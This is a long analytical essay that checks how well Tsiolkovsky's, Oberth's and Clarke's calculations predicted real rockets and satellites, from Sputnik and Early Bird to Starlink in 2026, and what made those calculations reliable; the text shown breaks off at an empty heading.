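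Shortly before the Wright brothers flew, the astronomer Simon Newcomb wrote that "no possible combination of known substances", machinery and forces could carry people long distances through the air. He explicitly ruled out every combination, but he could not have examined them all, and Clarke thought that he did not understand aerodynamics well enough to find a limit that applied to all of them.

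This doesn't mean that people who claim something is possible are usually right. A design that ignores the heat of re-entry has not been shown to work, even if its other figures are correct. Critics are also entitled to doubt a design without proving that every alternative must fail. In 1923 nobody had tested Oberth's thin tanks or his cooling system, so a reader could reasonably have asked for a test before believing in them. The examiners of his thesis made a much stronger claim when they called the whole idea utopian.

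### Was it a failure of nerve?

Clarke divided mistaken denials into two kinds. In a failure of nerve, a critic has all the relevant facts but will not accept where they lead. In a failure of imagination, the critic reasons correctly from the known facts but does not allow for a vital one that nobody has discovered. His example of the second kind is Ernest Rutherford, who mocked the idea of harnessing atomic energy and died in 1937, before the discovery of uranium fission. Clarke attributed the mistake of spaceflight's opponents to a failure of nerve, which he called "not so much intellectual as moral" in a passage reproduced in *Quotes* (Arsov, 2025).

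The charge fits Woolley's 1936 review reasonably well, since Tsiolkovsky, Goddard and Oberth had published the basic calculations by then. It fits the others less well. Bickerton and the New York Times writer misunderstood how rockets work, and more courage would not have corrected them. Campbell chose a bad flight plan, and Clarke himself complained that Campbell had not consulted the existing literature. Clarke admitted that the works of Tsiolkovsky and Oberth would have been very hard to find in 1941, though Goddard's paper was available.

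Clarke was least fair to Bush and Woolley, whose objections were partly about engineering and money. Elsewhere in the book, he was more generous to Charles Babbage, the nineteenth-century mathematician who designed a mechanical computer but could not finish it. Clarke blamed the lack of precise enough machine tools and wrote that Babbage had been born a hundred years too soon. Someone in the 1820s could have correctly predicted that the machine would not be finished for many years without denying that it was possible.

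Clarke conceded in a later edition that he and other promoters of spaceflight had underestimated its cost. He wrote that they would have been completely discouraged if they had known in the 1930s that it would take billions of dollars. This makes it odd to treat Woolley's concern about money as a lack of courage.

Clarke concluded that anything theoretically possible will be achieved "if it is desired greatly enough". This is hard to test, because if nobody builds a machine, one can always say that nobody wanted it enough. His examples are also one-sided, because he collected cases in which experts had wrongly called something impossible. To find out how often such claims are wrong, he would also have needed ones that held up, such as the claim that perpetual motion is impossible. Observational Epidemiology's *Remembering the future* (2017) judges his own forecasts remarkably good up to 25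 or 30 years ahead and bad beyond that.

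## How closely did the craft that flew match the papers?

The speeds, orbits and mass ratios in the papers closely matched those of the craft that flew, but engineers used only some of the suggested materials and machinery and replaced the rest. Predictions about cost were mostly wrong, as were claims that a job could be done in only one way or would need people on board.

| Item | On paper | As built | Year flown |
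|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel | Tsiolkovsky, 1903: hydrogen and oxygen, exhaust velocity 5.7 km/s | R-7: kerosene and oxygen, 3.0 km/s. Centaur: hydrogen and oxygen, 4.2 km/s | 1957, 1963 |
| Stages | Tsiolkovsky, 1929: seven rockets, 252 tonnes at the start, 9 tonnes at orbital velocity | R-7: a core and four boosters, 267 tonnes at launch, 7.6 tonnes in orbit | 1957 |
| Tanks | Oberth, 1923: thin copper and lead, stiff from internal pressure | Atlas: thin stainless steel, stiff from internal pressure | 1958 |
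| Steering | Tsiolkovsky, 1903: spinning discs and a plate in the exhaust | V-2: gyroscopes and four graphite vanes in the exhaust | 1942 |
| Cooling | Tsiolkovsky, 1903: liquid metal, or the propellants themselves | V-2: its own alcohol | 1942 |
| Crewed ship | Oberth, 1923: 300 tonnes, one observer | Vostok: about 280 tonnes, one cosmonaut | 1961 |
| Fixed relay | Clarke, 1945: an orbit 42,000 km from the Earth's centre | Syncom III: the same orbit | 1964 |
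| Transmitter | Clarke, 1945: about 10 W from point to point, 50 W to 1.2 kW for broadcasting | Early Bird: two transmitters of 6 W | 1965 |
| Electricity | Clarke, 1945: a solar steam engine, or perhaps photoelectric cells | Early Bird: 6,000 solar cells | 1965 |
| World coverage | Clarke, 1945: three crewed stations | Intelsat: satellites over three oceans, with no crew | 1969 |
| Atomic rocket | Clarke, 1945: exhaust about a thousand times faster | Ground tests only, about 8 km/s | never |

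### The rockets

The R-7, a Soviet missile, launched Sputnik on 4 October 1957. Tsiolkovsky had assumed a petroleum fuel and an exhaust velocity of 3 km/s for his rocket trains of 1929, and the R-7 matched both almost exactly. It also put nearly as much mass into orbit as his train of seven rockets would have. Most of that mass was the empty core stage, since Sputnik itself was an 84 kg ball with two radio transmitters and batteries that lasted three weeks.

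The agreement on mass is partly luck, because two of Tsiolkovsky's errors roughly cancelled. He ignored losses to gravity and air, which made his train look better than it was. But he also assumed that the structure would weigh 30% as much as the fuel, while the R-7's tanks and engines weighed only about 9% as much as its propellant.

The R-7's core stood between four boosters, rather than in line with them like the cars of a train. All five lit on the ground, so the designers didn't have to start an engine in flight, and the boosters dropped away after about two minutes. Oberth and Clarke had planned to stack their rocket stages and burn them one after another. The closest design on paper was Tsiolkovsky's late plan for a squadron of rocket planes.

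Hydrogen took longer. Tsiolkovsky did his 1903 calculations for hydrogen, although the drawing in his paper labels the fuel a liquid hydrocarbon, and near the end of his life he judged hydrogen unsuitable because it was so light and hard to store. The engineers of Centaur, an American upper stage, ran into these difficulties. The first Centaur flew on 8 May 1962 and exploded after 54 seconds. According to *On This Day in Space*, the insulation panels around the hydrogen tank could not withstand the pressure of the flight, and the tank ruptured. Time's *Hoofs of Hydrogen* reported that the project was already 18 months late. NASA moved it to another research centre, where engineers added baffles to stop the fuel from sloshing and shortened a critical step in starting the engines from 24 seconds to four.

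The second Centaur flew on 27 November 1963 and, according to NASA, was the first to burn hydrogen and oxygen in flight. Its exhaust velocity was at the top of the 3.8 to 4.2 km/s range Oberth had expected. Like his hydrogen stage, it sat on top of a rocket that burned a denser fuel. Versions of its engine were still in use sixty years later, according to Spaceflight Now's *Aerojet Rocketdyne, ULA mark 60th anniversary of RL10 rocket engine*.

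Tsiolkovsky had also rejected solid propellants as too weak and too likely to explode. In February 1961 the American Scout reached orbit on solid propellant alone, which showed that hydrogen, though it made orbit easier to reach, was not necessary. With an exhaust velocity of 2.5 km/s and a velocity budget of 9.4 km/s, a rocket needs an overall mass ratio of 43. Scout had four stages, which together reach that figure if each has a ratio of about 2.6.

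Oberth's thin tanks worked once engineers changed the metal. The Atlas missile's stainless steel tanks were so thin that they would crumple without pressure inside. An Atlas reached orbit in December 1958 after dropping two of its three engines but none of its tanks.

Tsiolkovsky's ideas about steering held up well, considering he had only sketched them. He proposed spinning discs that would keep their direction while the rocket turned around them. Springs between the discs and the rocket would register the turn and switch on a current, which would shift a weight inside the rocket. The V-2's gyroscopes worked on the same principle, but the V-2 steered by moving vanes in the exhaust and rudders on the fins. Tsiolkovsky had suggested a plate in the exhaust, but only to stop the rocket from rolling. He had also thought of turning the mouth of the exhaust pipe, and many later rockets steer by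 swivelling their engines.

Engineers chose the simplest of his suggestions for cooling the engine. The V-2's alcohol fuel flowed through a double wall around the combustion chamber before it burned, and some of it seeped through small holes to form a cool film on the inside. The fuel was on board anyway, so a jacket of liquid metal would only have added weight.

Vostok, which carried Yuri Gagarin around the Earth on 12 April 1961, came close to Oberth's Model E in launch weight. All three of its stages burned kerosene, and the ship weighed 4.7 tonnes. Oberth's design had a parachute but no protection from the heat of re-entry, while Vostok's cabin had a thick coating that carried heat away as it charred and wore off. Gagarin ejected at about 7 km and came down under his own parachute.

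The atomic rocket is the worst failure in the table. In an epilogue to his article, Clarke expected atomic power to raise exhaust velocities about a thousandfold, to some 3,000 km/s. Splitting a kilogram of uranium does release enough energy to drive the fragments out at more than 10,000 km/s, but a solid reactor that heats hydrogen can get only as hot as its materials can withstand. American engineers tested such engines on the ground in the 1960s and reached about 8 km/s, between two and three times the chemical exhaust velocity Clarke had assumed. He had calculated the rest of his system step by step, but he gave no design for this engine.

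### From a balloon to three oceans

Whalen recounts that in 1954 and 1955 John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories compared a mirror in space, a repeater in a medium orbit and a repeater in a 24-hour orbit as possible relays. Pierce estimated that a satellite could carry 1,000 telephone calls at once. The first transatlantic telephone cable was to carry 36 and cost $30–50 million, and at that price per call, 1,000 calls would be worth roughly a billion dollars. Pierce wondered whether a satellite could be worth that much.

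The first relay was the Atlas of December 1958, which broadcast a Christmas message from President Eisenhower. In *Foreseeing the Future*, an essay first published in 1962, Clarke (2024) counted this as the first use of his idea. Echo, which followed in 1960, was a metal-coated balloon 30 metres wide and about 1,600 km up that only reflected radio waves. Little of the transmitted power reaches a balloon, and the balloon scatters it in all directions, so the signal weakens with the square of the distance on the way up and again on the way down. In a geostationary orbit, some 22 times higher, the same balloon would return a signal about 250,000 times weaker. Clarke's orbit therefore needed a satellite that amplified the signal.

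AT&T's Telstar did that from July 1962, in an orbit between about 950 and 5,600 km up. It could link America and Europe for only about twenty minutes at a time, while huge antennas turned to follow it. It also passed through belts of charged particles that nobody knew about before 1958. Radiation, made worse by an American nuclear test the day before the launch, damaged its transistors within months, which none of the three men could have allowed for.

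The American Defense Department was meanwhile planning Advent, a satellite for the 24-hour orbit. It weighed 500 to 1,000 pounds and needed the unfinished Centaur rocket. When the department cancelled it in 1962, many people thought 24-hour satellites had no future, according to Whalen. A year later the Hughes company's Syncom, which was light enough for the smaller Delta rocket, proved them wrong. In 1964 Syncom satellites relayed parts of the Tokyo Olympics.

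Congress authorised the Communications Satellite Corporation (Comsat) in 1962. Comsat raised $200 million, enough for dozens of satellites in medium orbits, but chose the 24-hour orbit, partly because of cost. It launched Early Bird on 6 April 1965. Intelsat, an international organisation, took over the system, extended it to the Pacific and then the Indian Ocean, and completed the global network in July 1969, days before half a billion people watched the Moon landing.

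Clarke wanted to broadcast to the public, so he put his stations above the land. Early Bird's customers mostly wanted to connect continents, and a satellite over the middle of the Atlantic can reach both sides.

### Early Bird and Clarke's figures

Early Bird weighed 39 kg in orbit and had two 6-watt transmitters, according to Astronautix. Its designers expected it to last 18 months, but it worked for three and a half years. It could carry 240 telephone calls or one television channel. Joseph Pelton, a satellite communications specialist, described the channel to SpaceNews as low-quality and black-and-white.

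Its power was close to the 10 watts or so Clarke suggested for point-to-point links. But Clarke did not say how big the antennas at the other end had to be. The first ground stations had dishes 100 feet wide with specially cooled amplifiers, and cost up to $10 million each. A dish that size collects 10,000 times as much power as one of the foot-wide mirrors Clarke imagined for broadcasting.

Early Bird needed such large dishes partly because about 95% of the power it transmitted missed the Earth. It spun to stay steady, so its antenna had to send radio waves out in a flat ring all around it. Clarke had assumed that nearly all of the power would reach the Earth. Later satellites, which held still and kept an antenna pointed at the Earth, came closer to his assumption.

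He had also proposed saving power by using larger reflectors to cover a single country. Whalen estimates that a one-watt transmitter aimed at the eastern United States is as good as 1,000 watts sent in all directions. Narrow beams and transmitters of 50 to 300 watts allowed small dishes to receive television from space. Hughes began selling satellite television to American homes in 1994, with dishes a foot and a half wide.

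### Why nobody had to live there

Clarke didn't explain why his relay needed a crew, but the electronics of 1945 would have been reason enough. They depended on vacuum tubes, which eventually burn out. If a station has 1,000 tubes that each last about 5,000 hours, one fails every five hours on average, and somebody has to replace it.

A transistor, which Bell Laboratories first demonstrated in 1947, controls a current inside a solid crystal. Unlike a vacuum tube, it has no hot part to burn out, and it uses much less power. The early satellites still needed tubes for the final amplifier, but engineers could make one or two tubes last for years.

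Supplies were another reason to leave people out. A person uses about 5 kg of food, water and oxygen a day, so in eight days one crew member would use supplies weighing as much as Early Bird itself. It was cheaper to let a satellite fail and launch another than to keep a crew supplied.

Solar cells likewise replaced an engine that needed maintenance. They have none of a steam engine's boiler, pumps, seals or moving parts. Bell Laboratories made the first practical silicon cell in 1954. It turned about 6% of sunlight into electricity, well below the 25% that Clarke had counted on. But a satellite without a crew needed very little power, and Early Bird ran on roughly 40 watts.

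Clarke's steam engine also had a flaw in its physics. He expected it to be very efficient because its cold end could be close to absolute zero. But in a vacuum an engine can shed waste heat only by radiating it, and a surface at a tenth of the temperature radiates one ten-thousandth as much heat. To supply 1.2 kW at 25% efficiency, the engine has to shed 3.6 kW. A black radiator at room temperature (300 kelvin) needs an area of about 8 square metres. At 30 kelvin it needs 78,000 square metres, about ten times the area of the 50-metre mirror Clarke proposed for collecting sunlight. His engine could have worked with a warm radiator, but not at the efficiency he hoped for.

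### A crowded sky

Clarke wrote that receiving mirrors would point at a sky that "could contain no other source of signal", but Karl Jansky had reported radio noise from space twelve years earlier. In 1964 Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson, using an antenna that Bell Laboratories had built for Echo, found a faint radio hiss coming from every direction, left over from the early universe. It was far too weak to matter to a receiver of 1945.

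The Sun is a stronger source of radio noise. For several days around each equinox, it passes directly behind a geostationary satellite as seen from a given antenna and drowns out the signal for a few minutes each day.

Other satellites cause more interference than any natural source. *GEO FSS communications satellites tracker 2026* (Leathem, 2026) lists over 350 commercial satellites for the geostationary orbit, about one for every degree of the circle. At Clarke's wavelength of 10 cm, a mirror a foot wide takes in about 19 degrees of sky, so it would pick up more than a dozen satellites at once if they all used the same frequency. Operators have to share out positions and frequencies, whereas Clarke promised an almost unlimited number of channels.

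### Cost, cables and delay

Oberth gave a price for reaching orbit, unlike Tsiolkovsky in 1903 or Clarke. His 50,000 to 60,000 marks for carrying 2 tonnes comes to 25 to 30 marks a kilogram, or about $7 at the exchange rate of the 1920s. In the early 1990s a launch cost about $75 million, by Whalen's figures, and carried a satellite nearly thirty times as heavy as Early Bird, which comes to about $65,000 a kilogram. Even allowing for inflation and the higher orbit, Oberth's figure was too low by a factor of several hundred.

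None of the three analysed how cables might develop. Whalen writes that Early Bird had almost ten times the capacity of the undersea cables at almost a tenth of the price. The capacity claim is too generous. The satellite had nearly seven times the capacity of the original 36-circuit cable, but daviddarling.info's *Early Bird* puts the total for all transatlantic cables at 412 circuits, so the satellite increased transatlantic capacity by a little over half.

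By 1962 Clarke had compared satellites with undersea cables, and he made the same kind of mistake as the critics of spaceflight. He wrote that the newer cables carried about a hundred circuits and that there was "not much room for further improvement". The first transatlantic glass-fibre cable opened in 1988 and could carry about 40,000 calls. It ended the satellites' price advantage between fixed points, but they kept an advantage in broadcasting, where one signal serves everybody below.

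Signal delay also counted against satellites, because it makes telephone conversation awkward and cables have far less of it. Delay matters even more to computers that exchange many short messages, a use nobody had in mind in 1945.

### Satellites in 2026

The first advantage Clarke listed for his system was that it was "the only way" to cover the whole world with every type of service. The largest satellite network now, Starlink, run by the American company SpaceX, uses low orbits, which he had not chosen. Its satellites fly about 480 to 550 km up, according to Orbital Radar's *How Many Starlink Satellites Are There?*. A signal takes under 4 milliseconds to travel straight up to a satellite at 550 km and back, about a 65th of the time it takes with a geostationary satellite.

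Low orbits require many satellites because each one covers at most 4% of the Earth's surface, compared with 42% from geostationary orbit, and stays in view for only minutes. The customer's antenna has to follow each satellite and then switch to the next. A flat panel of many small antennas can do this without moving, by using tiny differences in timing between them to steer the beam. Clarke argued for a fixed satellite on the assumption that following a moving one meant turning a dish.

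In the 1990s Iridium spent more than $3 billion on a system of 66 low-orbit satellites for hand-held telephones. The system worked, but too few people bought the service, and the company went bankrupt in 1999. New owners kept the system running, and Jonathan's Space Pages (2026) counts 67 active Iridium satellites.

SpaceX launched its first 60 Starlink satellites in May 2019. By 26 November 2026, 11,177 of the 17,316 active satellites in orbit were Starlinks, according to Jonathan's Space Pages' *Satellite statistics* (2026). The Starlinks weigh 6,276 tonnes in total, or about 560 kg each, fourteen times as much as Early Bird. Telecompaper's *SpaceX Q3 revenues nearly triple on AI business expansion, Starlink growth* reports 13.6 million subscribers at the end of September, up from 12.0 million three months earlier. SpaceX's connectivity business took in $5.25 billion in the third quarter.

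Clarke's orbit is still busy, but customers ordered only seven new satellites for it in 2024, the fewest since 1994 (Analysys Mason, *GEO satellite communications market players must pivot or perish*). SES, a Luxembourg company, bought Intelsat in July 2025 and now has about 100 geostationary satellites. Bryan Benedict, an SES director, called the purchase necessary for survival and said the company would not replace most of the fleet like for like (Advanced Television, *SES predicts end of ‘big’ Geo satellites*, 2026). In May 2026 SES cancelled two satellites that Intelsat had planned (Forrester, *The end of GEO?*, 2026).

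## Did the papers help to cause spaceflight, and did they predict its date?

Oberth's book helped bring about the rockets that later proved him right. Tsiolkovsky influenced some Soviet rocket engineers, though probably less than Soviet tributes suggest, and Clarke's article seems to have had little effect on the people who built the first geostationary satellites. All three men guessed at dates but had no way to calculate them.

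A forecast can help cause what it predicts. If a writer predicts a satellite by 1955 and an inspired reader raises the money for one, the prediction shows less foresight than it seems. But inspiration can't change how much speed a rocket gains from its propellant. If Oberth had got the physics wrong, his readers would have built rockets that could not reach space. So his influence weakens the evidence that he could foresee dates or design choices, but hardly affects the evidence that he was right about feasibility.

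### From Oberth's book to the V-2

The German Rocket Society began in 1927, and History of Information calls Oberth's book highly influential on its founding. Most of the early German rocketeers joined, including Wernher von Braun, who helped Oberth test his engine in 1930. In 1932 the German army hired von Braun to develop rockets as weapons, and he later directed the engineering of the V-2.

So a chain of people connects the book to the missile, but the army independently wanted a weapon that could reach farther than a gun, and it could spend far more than a club of enthusiasts. Oberth joined the army's rocket centre at Peenemünde only in 1941, after von Braun's team had settled most of the V-2's design.

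After the war, von Braun's group moved to the United States and built the rocket that launched the first American satellite in 1958. Soviet engineers copied the V-2 before designing larger missiles. Pelton (2025) considers the V-1 and V-2 perhaps the most relevant starting point for the history of today's space industry. An essay in The Space Review accepts that everyone adopted the V-2's technology, but argues that its success as a launch vehicle harmed the development of space travel.

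Someone would have built a liquid-fuel rocket without Oberth, because Robert Goddard did. *The origins of liquid-fueled rockets* (Launius and Coopersmith, 2025) traces Goddard's interest to science fiction. At 19 he proposed reaching orbit with several cannons nested inside one another, an idea that eventually led him to multistage rockets. In 1916 he received $5,000 from the Smithsonian Institution, and on 16 March 1926 his first liquid-fuel rocket flew for 2.5 seconds and climbed 41 feet. None of his later rockets got higher than about 3 km. The V-2, which had an army's money and staff, reached 174.6 km.

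### Tsiolkovsky's readers

Launius and Coopersmith describe Tsiolkovsky's work as virtually unknown outside Russia until the 1920s, so it can't explain what Goddard and Oberth did. His influence within Russia is harder to measure. After Sputnik, the Soviet government had a strong motive to present its success as the product of a Russian tradition, so tributes from that period are weak evidence of his influence.

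Letters from Tsiolkovsky's lifetime are better evidence. Valentin Glushko, who later designed the R-7's engines, wrote to him in 1923, at the age of 15, to ask for his books, and Tsiolkovsky replied. Sergei Korolev, who led the development of the R-7 and Sputnik, sent Tsiolkovsky his own book on rocket flight in the mid-1930s. Tsiolkovsky praised the book in a letter to someone else, but complained that he couldn't thank Korolev, who had left no address. Korolev evidently respected him, but the two can't have been in regular contact, despite later stories about a visit to Kaluga.

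Mikhail Tikhonravov may be the closest technical link between Tsiolkovsky's papers and Soviet spaceflight. He edited Tsiolkovsky's works, and from the late 1940s he argued for clustering several rockets together, as Tsiolkovsky had done with his squadron of rocket planes. The R-7, which launched the first Soviet satellite, was such a cluster. But Korolev and Glushko had also spent months in Germany after the war studying the V-2. The first Soviet and American satellite launches both drew partly on the V-2, so they are not independent confirmations of the early papers.

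### Did the satellite engineers read Clarke?

Clarke's article attracted little attention when it came out. When Wireless World reprinted it in 1991 and claimed that it had caused a sensation, Clarke wrote to the editors that he recalled no reaction at all. Skogerboe and Baneke, who found the letter in his papers, date the article's fame to the years after Sputnik. NASA's history of communications satellites also concludes that the article had little lasting effect.

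John Pierce of Bell Laboratories first presented his comparison of satellite relays in a talk in 1954. In *ECHO*, he recalls that he had missed Clarke's paper and that the idea of communications satellites was already circulating. Clarke may have been partly responsible for that. In a memoir reprinted in Tedeschi's *Live Via Satellite* (1989), Clarke describes promoting the idea in a novel and in *The Exploration of Space*, which the American Book-of-the-Month Club distributed in 1952. Clarke supposed that by the mid-1950s everyone seriously interested in space travel knew about communications satellites, though few knew where the idea came from.

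Clarke was not sure that the idea had started with him either. Pierce reminded him of some stories George O. Smith had published in *Astounding Science Fiction* in 1942 and 1943, about a station that relays radio between the Earth and Venus. Clarke had read them during the war and thought they might have influenced him unconsciously.

Harold Rosen led the design of Syncom at Hughes, starting when his radar department had lost its work. The American military had cancelled the radar that Hughes was developing to intercept Soviet bombers, because the Soviet Union was replacing the bombers with missiles. In *Syncom*, Rosen names two sources for his satellite. One was his colleague Don Williams, who was already designing a navigation satellite for geostationary orbit. The other was a 1959 paper in which Pierce and Rudolf Kompfner calculated how little power a satellite needed to reach a ground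 station. Pierce and Kompfner thought geostationary orbit was too complicated to be practical, but Rosen had designed guided missiles and trusted his own judgement about the controls.

Rosen does not mention Clarke. Smithsonian magazine's *Spin Doctors* reports that Rosen knew nothing of Clarke's idea when he started, while MIT's *Inventor of the Week* says he learned about it from colleagues. Both could be true if the colleagues told him after he had begun. Rosen doesn't explain where Williams got his orbit, so Williams might have found the idea in Clarke's books. On the available evidence, though, the Hughes team chose the orbit through its own analysis. That makes Clarke less important as a cause of satellite communications and the agreement between his calculations and theirs more impressive.

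Clarke claimed only a little influence. He wrote that if he had not published in 1945, someone else would have by 1950 at the latest. Pierce's talk suggests that he was roughly right, though his 1950 date was a few years too early.

Clarke also described a forecast that may have helped to bring about what it predicted. In October 1961 he suggested to a meeting of rocket engineers that the 1964 Tokyo Olympics would be a good target for a satellite in a 24-hour orbit, an idea he had picked up in conversation a few days earlier. William Pickering, who ran the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, passed the suggestion on to Vice President Johnson, who put it into a speech the next evening. Clarke then felt confident enough to predict in print that most large cities would carry live pictures from Tokyo. Rosen mentions that Hughes received a request to cover the games but doesn't trace it to the speech.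 NASA had already ordered three Syncom satellites in August 1961, so Clarke's suggestion can't explain why the satellite existed, though it may have affected what people used it for.

### Were large rockets an accident?

The novelist Neal Stephenson argues in Slate's *Space Stasis* (2011) that large rockets came from a very unlikely series of events. Hitler devoted large resources to the V-2, although submarines or fighter planes would have served Germany better. Atomic bombs appeared at the same time. Stalin built his own in such secrecy that the Americans assumed the worst and developed the hydrogen bomb. Rockets of the 1950s were too expensive and inaccurate to be worth using for anything less destructive. The United States and the Soviet Union were on opposite sides of the planet, so their missiles had to reach almost orbital speed. They also competed for prestige in space with little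 regard for cost. Without all this, Stephenson writes, orbital rockets "would not have been developed so soon", and people might have found another way into space.

The point about geography is easy to check. To reach a target on the ground, ignoring the air, a missile needs a speed of at least

v = v₀ √(2s / (1 + s))

where v₀ is orbital velocity and s is the sine of half the angle between the launch site and the target, measured at the Earth's centre. For a target 1,000 km away this gives 3.0 km/s, and for one 10,000 km away it gives 7.2 km/s, or 91% of orbital velocity. If the Soviet Union and the United States had been neighbours, their missiles would have been of much less use for launching satellites. As it was, the R-7 launched Sputnik about six weeks after its first successful long-range test.

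His argument about money is less rigorous. He cites an estimate that each superpower spent $4 trillion on nuclear weapons and missiles together, but a few paragraphs later he has an imaginary businessman of the 1960s treat the same $4 trillion as the cost of the rockets and their supporting technology.

Some replies deal only with Stephenson's claim that people might have chosen something other than rockets. A commenter in a LessWrong discussion of *Space Stasis* knew of only three alternatives that might work. One of them, a cable reaching into space, would need a breakthrough in materials and might still be impossible. Another, a ship driven by nuclear explosions, would have to be enormous, and its fallout would kill people. Reason's *You Know Who Else Used Rockets?* adds that it often makes economic sense to use the equipment and skills people already have. These are good reasons to think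 that people would have ended up with rockets anyway, but not that they would have had them by 1957.

A better reply to the argument about timing is that a result can be likely even if the particular route to it was unlikely. Any detailed history looks improbable if one lists enough of its steps, so the argument depends on whether other routes could have led to orbit at about the same time. At least one of Stephenson's steps was unnecessary. The race to put people in space came after the R-7 had already reached orbit, so a rocket of that size could be built without it. The American Vanguard, which launched a 1.5 kg satellite in March 1958, was built as a research rocket, not to carry a bomb. Its engineers had learned from the V-2, so it still owed something to the war, but it weighed only about 10 tonnes, which shows that launching a small satellite did not require a missile built for hydrogen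 bombs.

Stephenson is still probably right that the arms race brought large rockets sooner. In 1946, engineers at RAND, a new research group working for the American air force, designed a satellite and estimated that it would take about five years and $150 million, but nobody paid for it. The Soviet government approved the R-7 in 1954 because it wanted a missile, and the rocket reached orbit three and a half years later.

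He was wrong to think that rockets had nearly reached their limit, and in 2011 he called any game-changing improvement physically impossible. SpaceX landed the first stage of an orbital rocket in 2015 and began reusing first stages in 2017. The company no longer had to throw away the most expensive part of the rocket after each launch, although the fuel was no more energetic than before.

### The dates they gave

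In a May Day broadcast near the end of his life, Tsiolkovsky said he had once thought trips to Mars were many hundreds of years away, but now believed that many of his listeners would live to see the first journey beyond the atmosphere. His rocket equation was the same as in 1903, but by the 1930s engineers in several countries were firing liquid-fuel rockets. Yuri Gagarin made that first journey less than thirty years after the broadcast.

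The table shows forecasts that other people made once the V-2 existed, along with some of Clarke's.

| Who and when | What they expected | By when | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarke, February 1945 | Instruments in orbit | 1950–1955 | 1957 |
| Clarke, February 1945 | Relays that stay above one spot | about 1995 | 1964, without a crew |
| Clarke, October 1945 | Satellites, then crewed orbital flights | "a few more years", then "a little later" | 1957 and 1961 |
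| German researchers, as Clarke reported in 1945 | A space station | 1995–2045 | Small stations from 1971 |
| US Army Air Forces spokesman, about 1946 | A missile to the Moon | about 1948 | 1959 |
| Clarke, 1962 | Megawatt transmitters in orbit | the 1970s | About 200 watts in 1976 |

Clarke knew of the German estimate only from an announcement made while he was writing. His October article in Wireless World (1945) gives the German station an orbital period of about four and a half hours, which puts it some 7,500 km up. That roughly fits the "sun gun", which German scientists described to American interrogators in 1945. It was a giant mirror for burning cities, based on Oberth's space mirrors. If the Germans meant the sun gun, nobody has built it, and the hundred years in their estimate have not yet passed.

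The forecast of a Moon missile appears in an article by Gatland, who doubted it at the time. He also quoted General Henry Arnold, commander of the American air force, who wrote in November 1945 that true spaceships were already "all but practicable" and would come in the foreseeable future. All of these people could look at the same V-2 and use the same rocket equation, but their forecasts for leaving the Earth ranged from eighteen months to a century.

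Clarke's forecast for the relay was thirty years too pessimistic if he meant any relay in a 24-hour orbit, but too optimistic if he meant the station with living quarters that he described in October, because nobody has yet lived in that orbit. In his memoir he admitted that in the spring of 1945 it never occurred to him that a communications satellite might fly within 13 years or a commercial service start within 20. He gave this as his excuse for not trying to patent the idea, which he sold for $40. A patent would have done him little good, since it would have expired after 17 years, just as Congress was setting up Comsat.

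### What the physics could say about timing

Engineers could use the calculations to work out how much faster their rockets needed to be. Clarke wrote in Wireless World that the A10, a transatlantic missile the Germans had planned, would have reached more than half of orbital velocity. He concluded that his station needed rockets "only twice as fast" as those already in the design stage. Doubling a rocket's speed requires much more than doubling its mass ratio. With an exhaust velocity of 2.2 km/s, a rocket needs a mass ratio of about 6 to reach 4 km/s and about 38 to reach 8 km/s, before losses. Engineers could estimate how long that work would take once it was funded, as the RAND group did, but they could not use the rocket equation to predict when governments would fund it.

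Clarke nevertheless gave planners advice that depended on timing. By October the atomic bomb had persuaded him that spaceflight was much closer than he had thought when he wrote to Wireless World in February. He was counting on atomic rockets, which never flew, and wrote that long chains of radio relays on the ground were hardly worth much effort and that even local television networks might last only 20 to 30 years. AT&T built a chain of relay towers across the United States that began carrying television from coast to coast in 1951. The first American satellite for domestic communications was launched in 1974.

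## What made these calculations reliable?

The calculations that proved correct compared a quantity with a limit. Tsiolkovsky only needed to know whether a future rocket could exceed 7.9 km/s, not its exact speed. He, Oberth and Clarke could make such comparisons because they could rely on tested laws of motion and measured properties of fuels and metals. Where they lacked these, they made bad mistakes, sometimes in the same paper as a correct calculation.

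### Exploratory engineering

Eric Drexler, an American engineer, uses the term exploratory engineering for using known physical law to design things that nobody can build yet, to learn what is possible. He has proposed factories that would assemble products molecule by molecule, and he models his study of them on Tsiolkovsky's work. Goodreads' *Radical Abundance Quotes* includes the three rules from his 2013 book: explore systems that current tools can't build, ask only questions that current science can answer, and think like an engineer.

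For Drexler, thinking like an engineer means looking for a design that works with room to spare. A scientist wants a theory that is exactly right, and one failed prediction can refute it. In a passage reprinted in Farnam Street's *The Difference Between Science And Engineering*, Drexler calls such predictions "brittle" and gives Newton's mechanics as an example. Einstein corrected Newton in 1905, two years after Tsiolkovsky's paper, but at orbital velocity the correction is less than one part in a billion, too small to affect Tsiolkovsky's results.

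Suppose an engineer calculates that a cable will have to carry 10 tonnes, and the calculation may be wrong by 10% either way. The load will almost certainly not be exactly 10 tonnes, but it will be at most 11, so the engineer can safely say that a cable able to hold 15 tonnes will not break. For an unexplained error of this size, Drexler advises adding a 50% margin and moving on.

The engineer also has to know how an error in one quantity affects the others. A rocket with an exhaust velocity of 3 km/s needs a mass ratio of 20 to meet a velocity budget of 9 km/s. If the exhaust turns out 10% slower, the rocket needs a ratio of 28, which is 40% more. A design with a ratio of 30, a margin of 50%, would cover that error but not a 20% shortfall in exhaust velocity, which requires a ratio of 43.

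Someone who doesn't have to build the machine can choose a design because it is easy to analyse. Nanowerk (2013) describes Drexler doing this with cautious assumptions, to find a level of performance that a real machine should at least match. Oberth also made a cautious assumption when he assumed a slow exhaust. Phoenix writes in *Science vs. engineering vs. theoretical applied nanotechnology* that Drexler also rejects any device that would need materials stronger than those known.

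### Leonardo's gears and wings

Drexler (2006), in *Engines of Creation 2.0*, uses Leonardo da Vinci to show the method's limits. Leonardo's gears and bearings were sound, but his flying machines failed because he had no science of aerodynamics.

Leonardo could work out what a gear would do from its shape. A wheel with 10 teeth turns a wheel with 40 teeth at a quarter of its own speed, whether a craftsman cuts them from wood in 1500 or from steel in 1900. Better tools make the gears smoother and stronger without changing the ratio.

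To design a wing, Leonardo needed to know how much weight it could lift at a given speed and how much power that would take. He could watch birds, but he couldn't safely scale up their proportions, because a bird twice as large in every dimension weighs eight times as much and has only four times the wing area. Without a way to calculate lift and drag, he could not tell whether a person's muscles were strong enough for flight.

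Human muscles are just barely strong enough for flight. In 1977 the Gossamer Condor flew a figure-of-eight course powered by its pilot's legs. It had a wingspan of 29 metres, weighed about 32 kg without the pilot, and used a propeller instead of flapping wings. Leonardo was right that people could fly by muscle power, but his drawings were not good evidence for it.

### Six conditions

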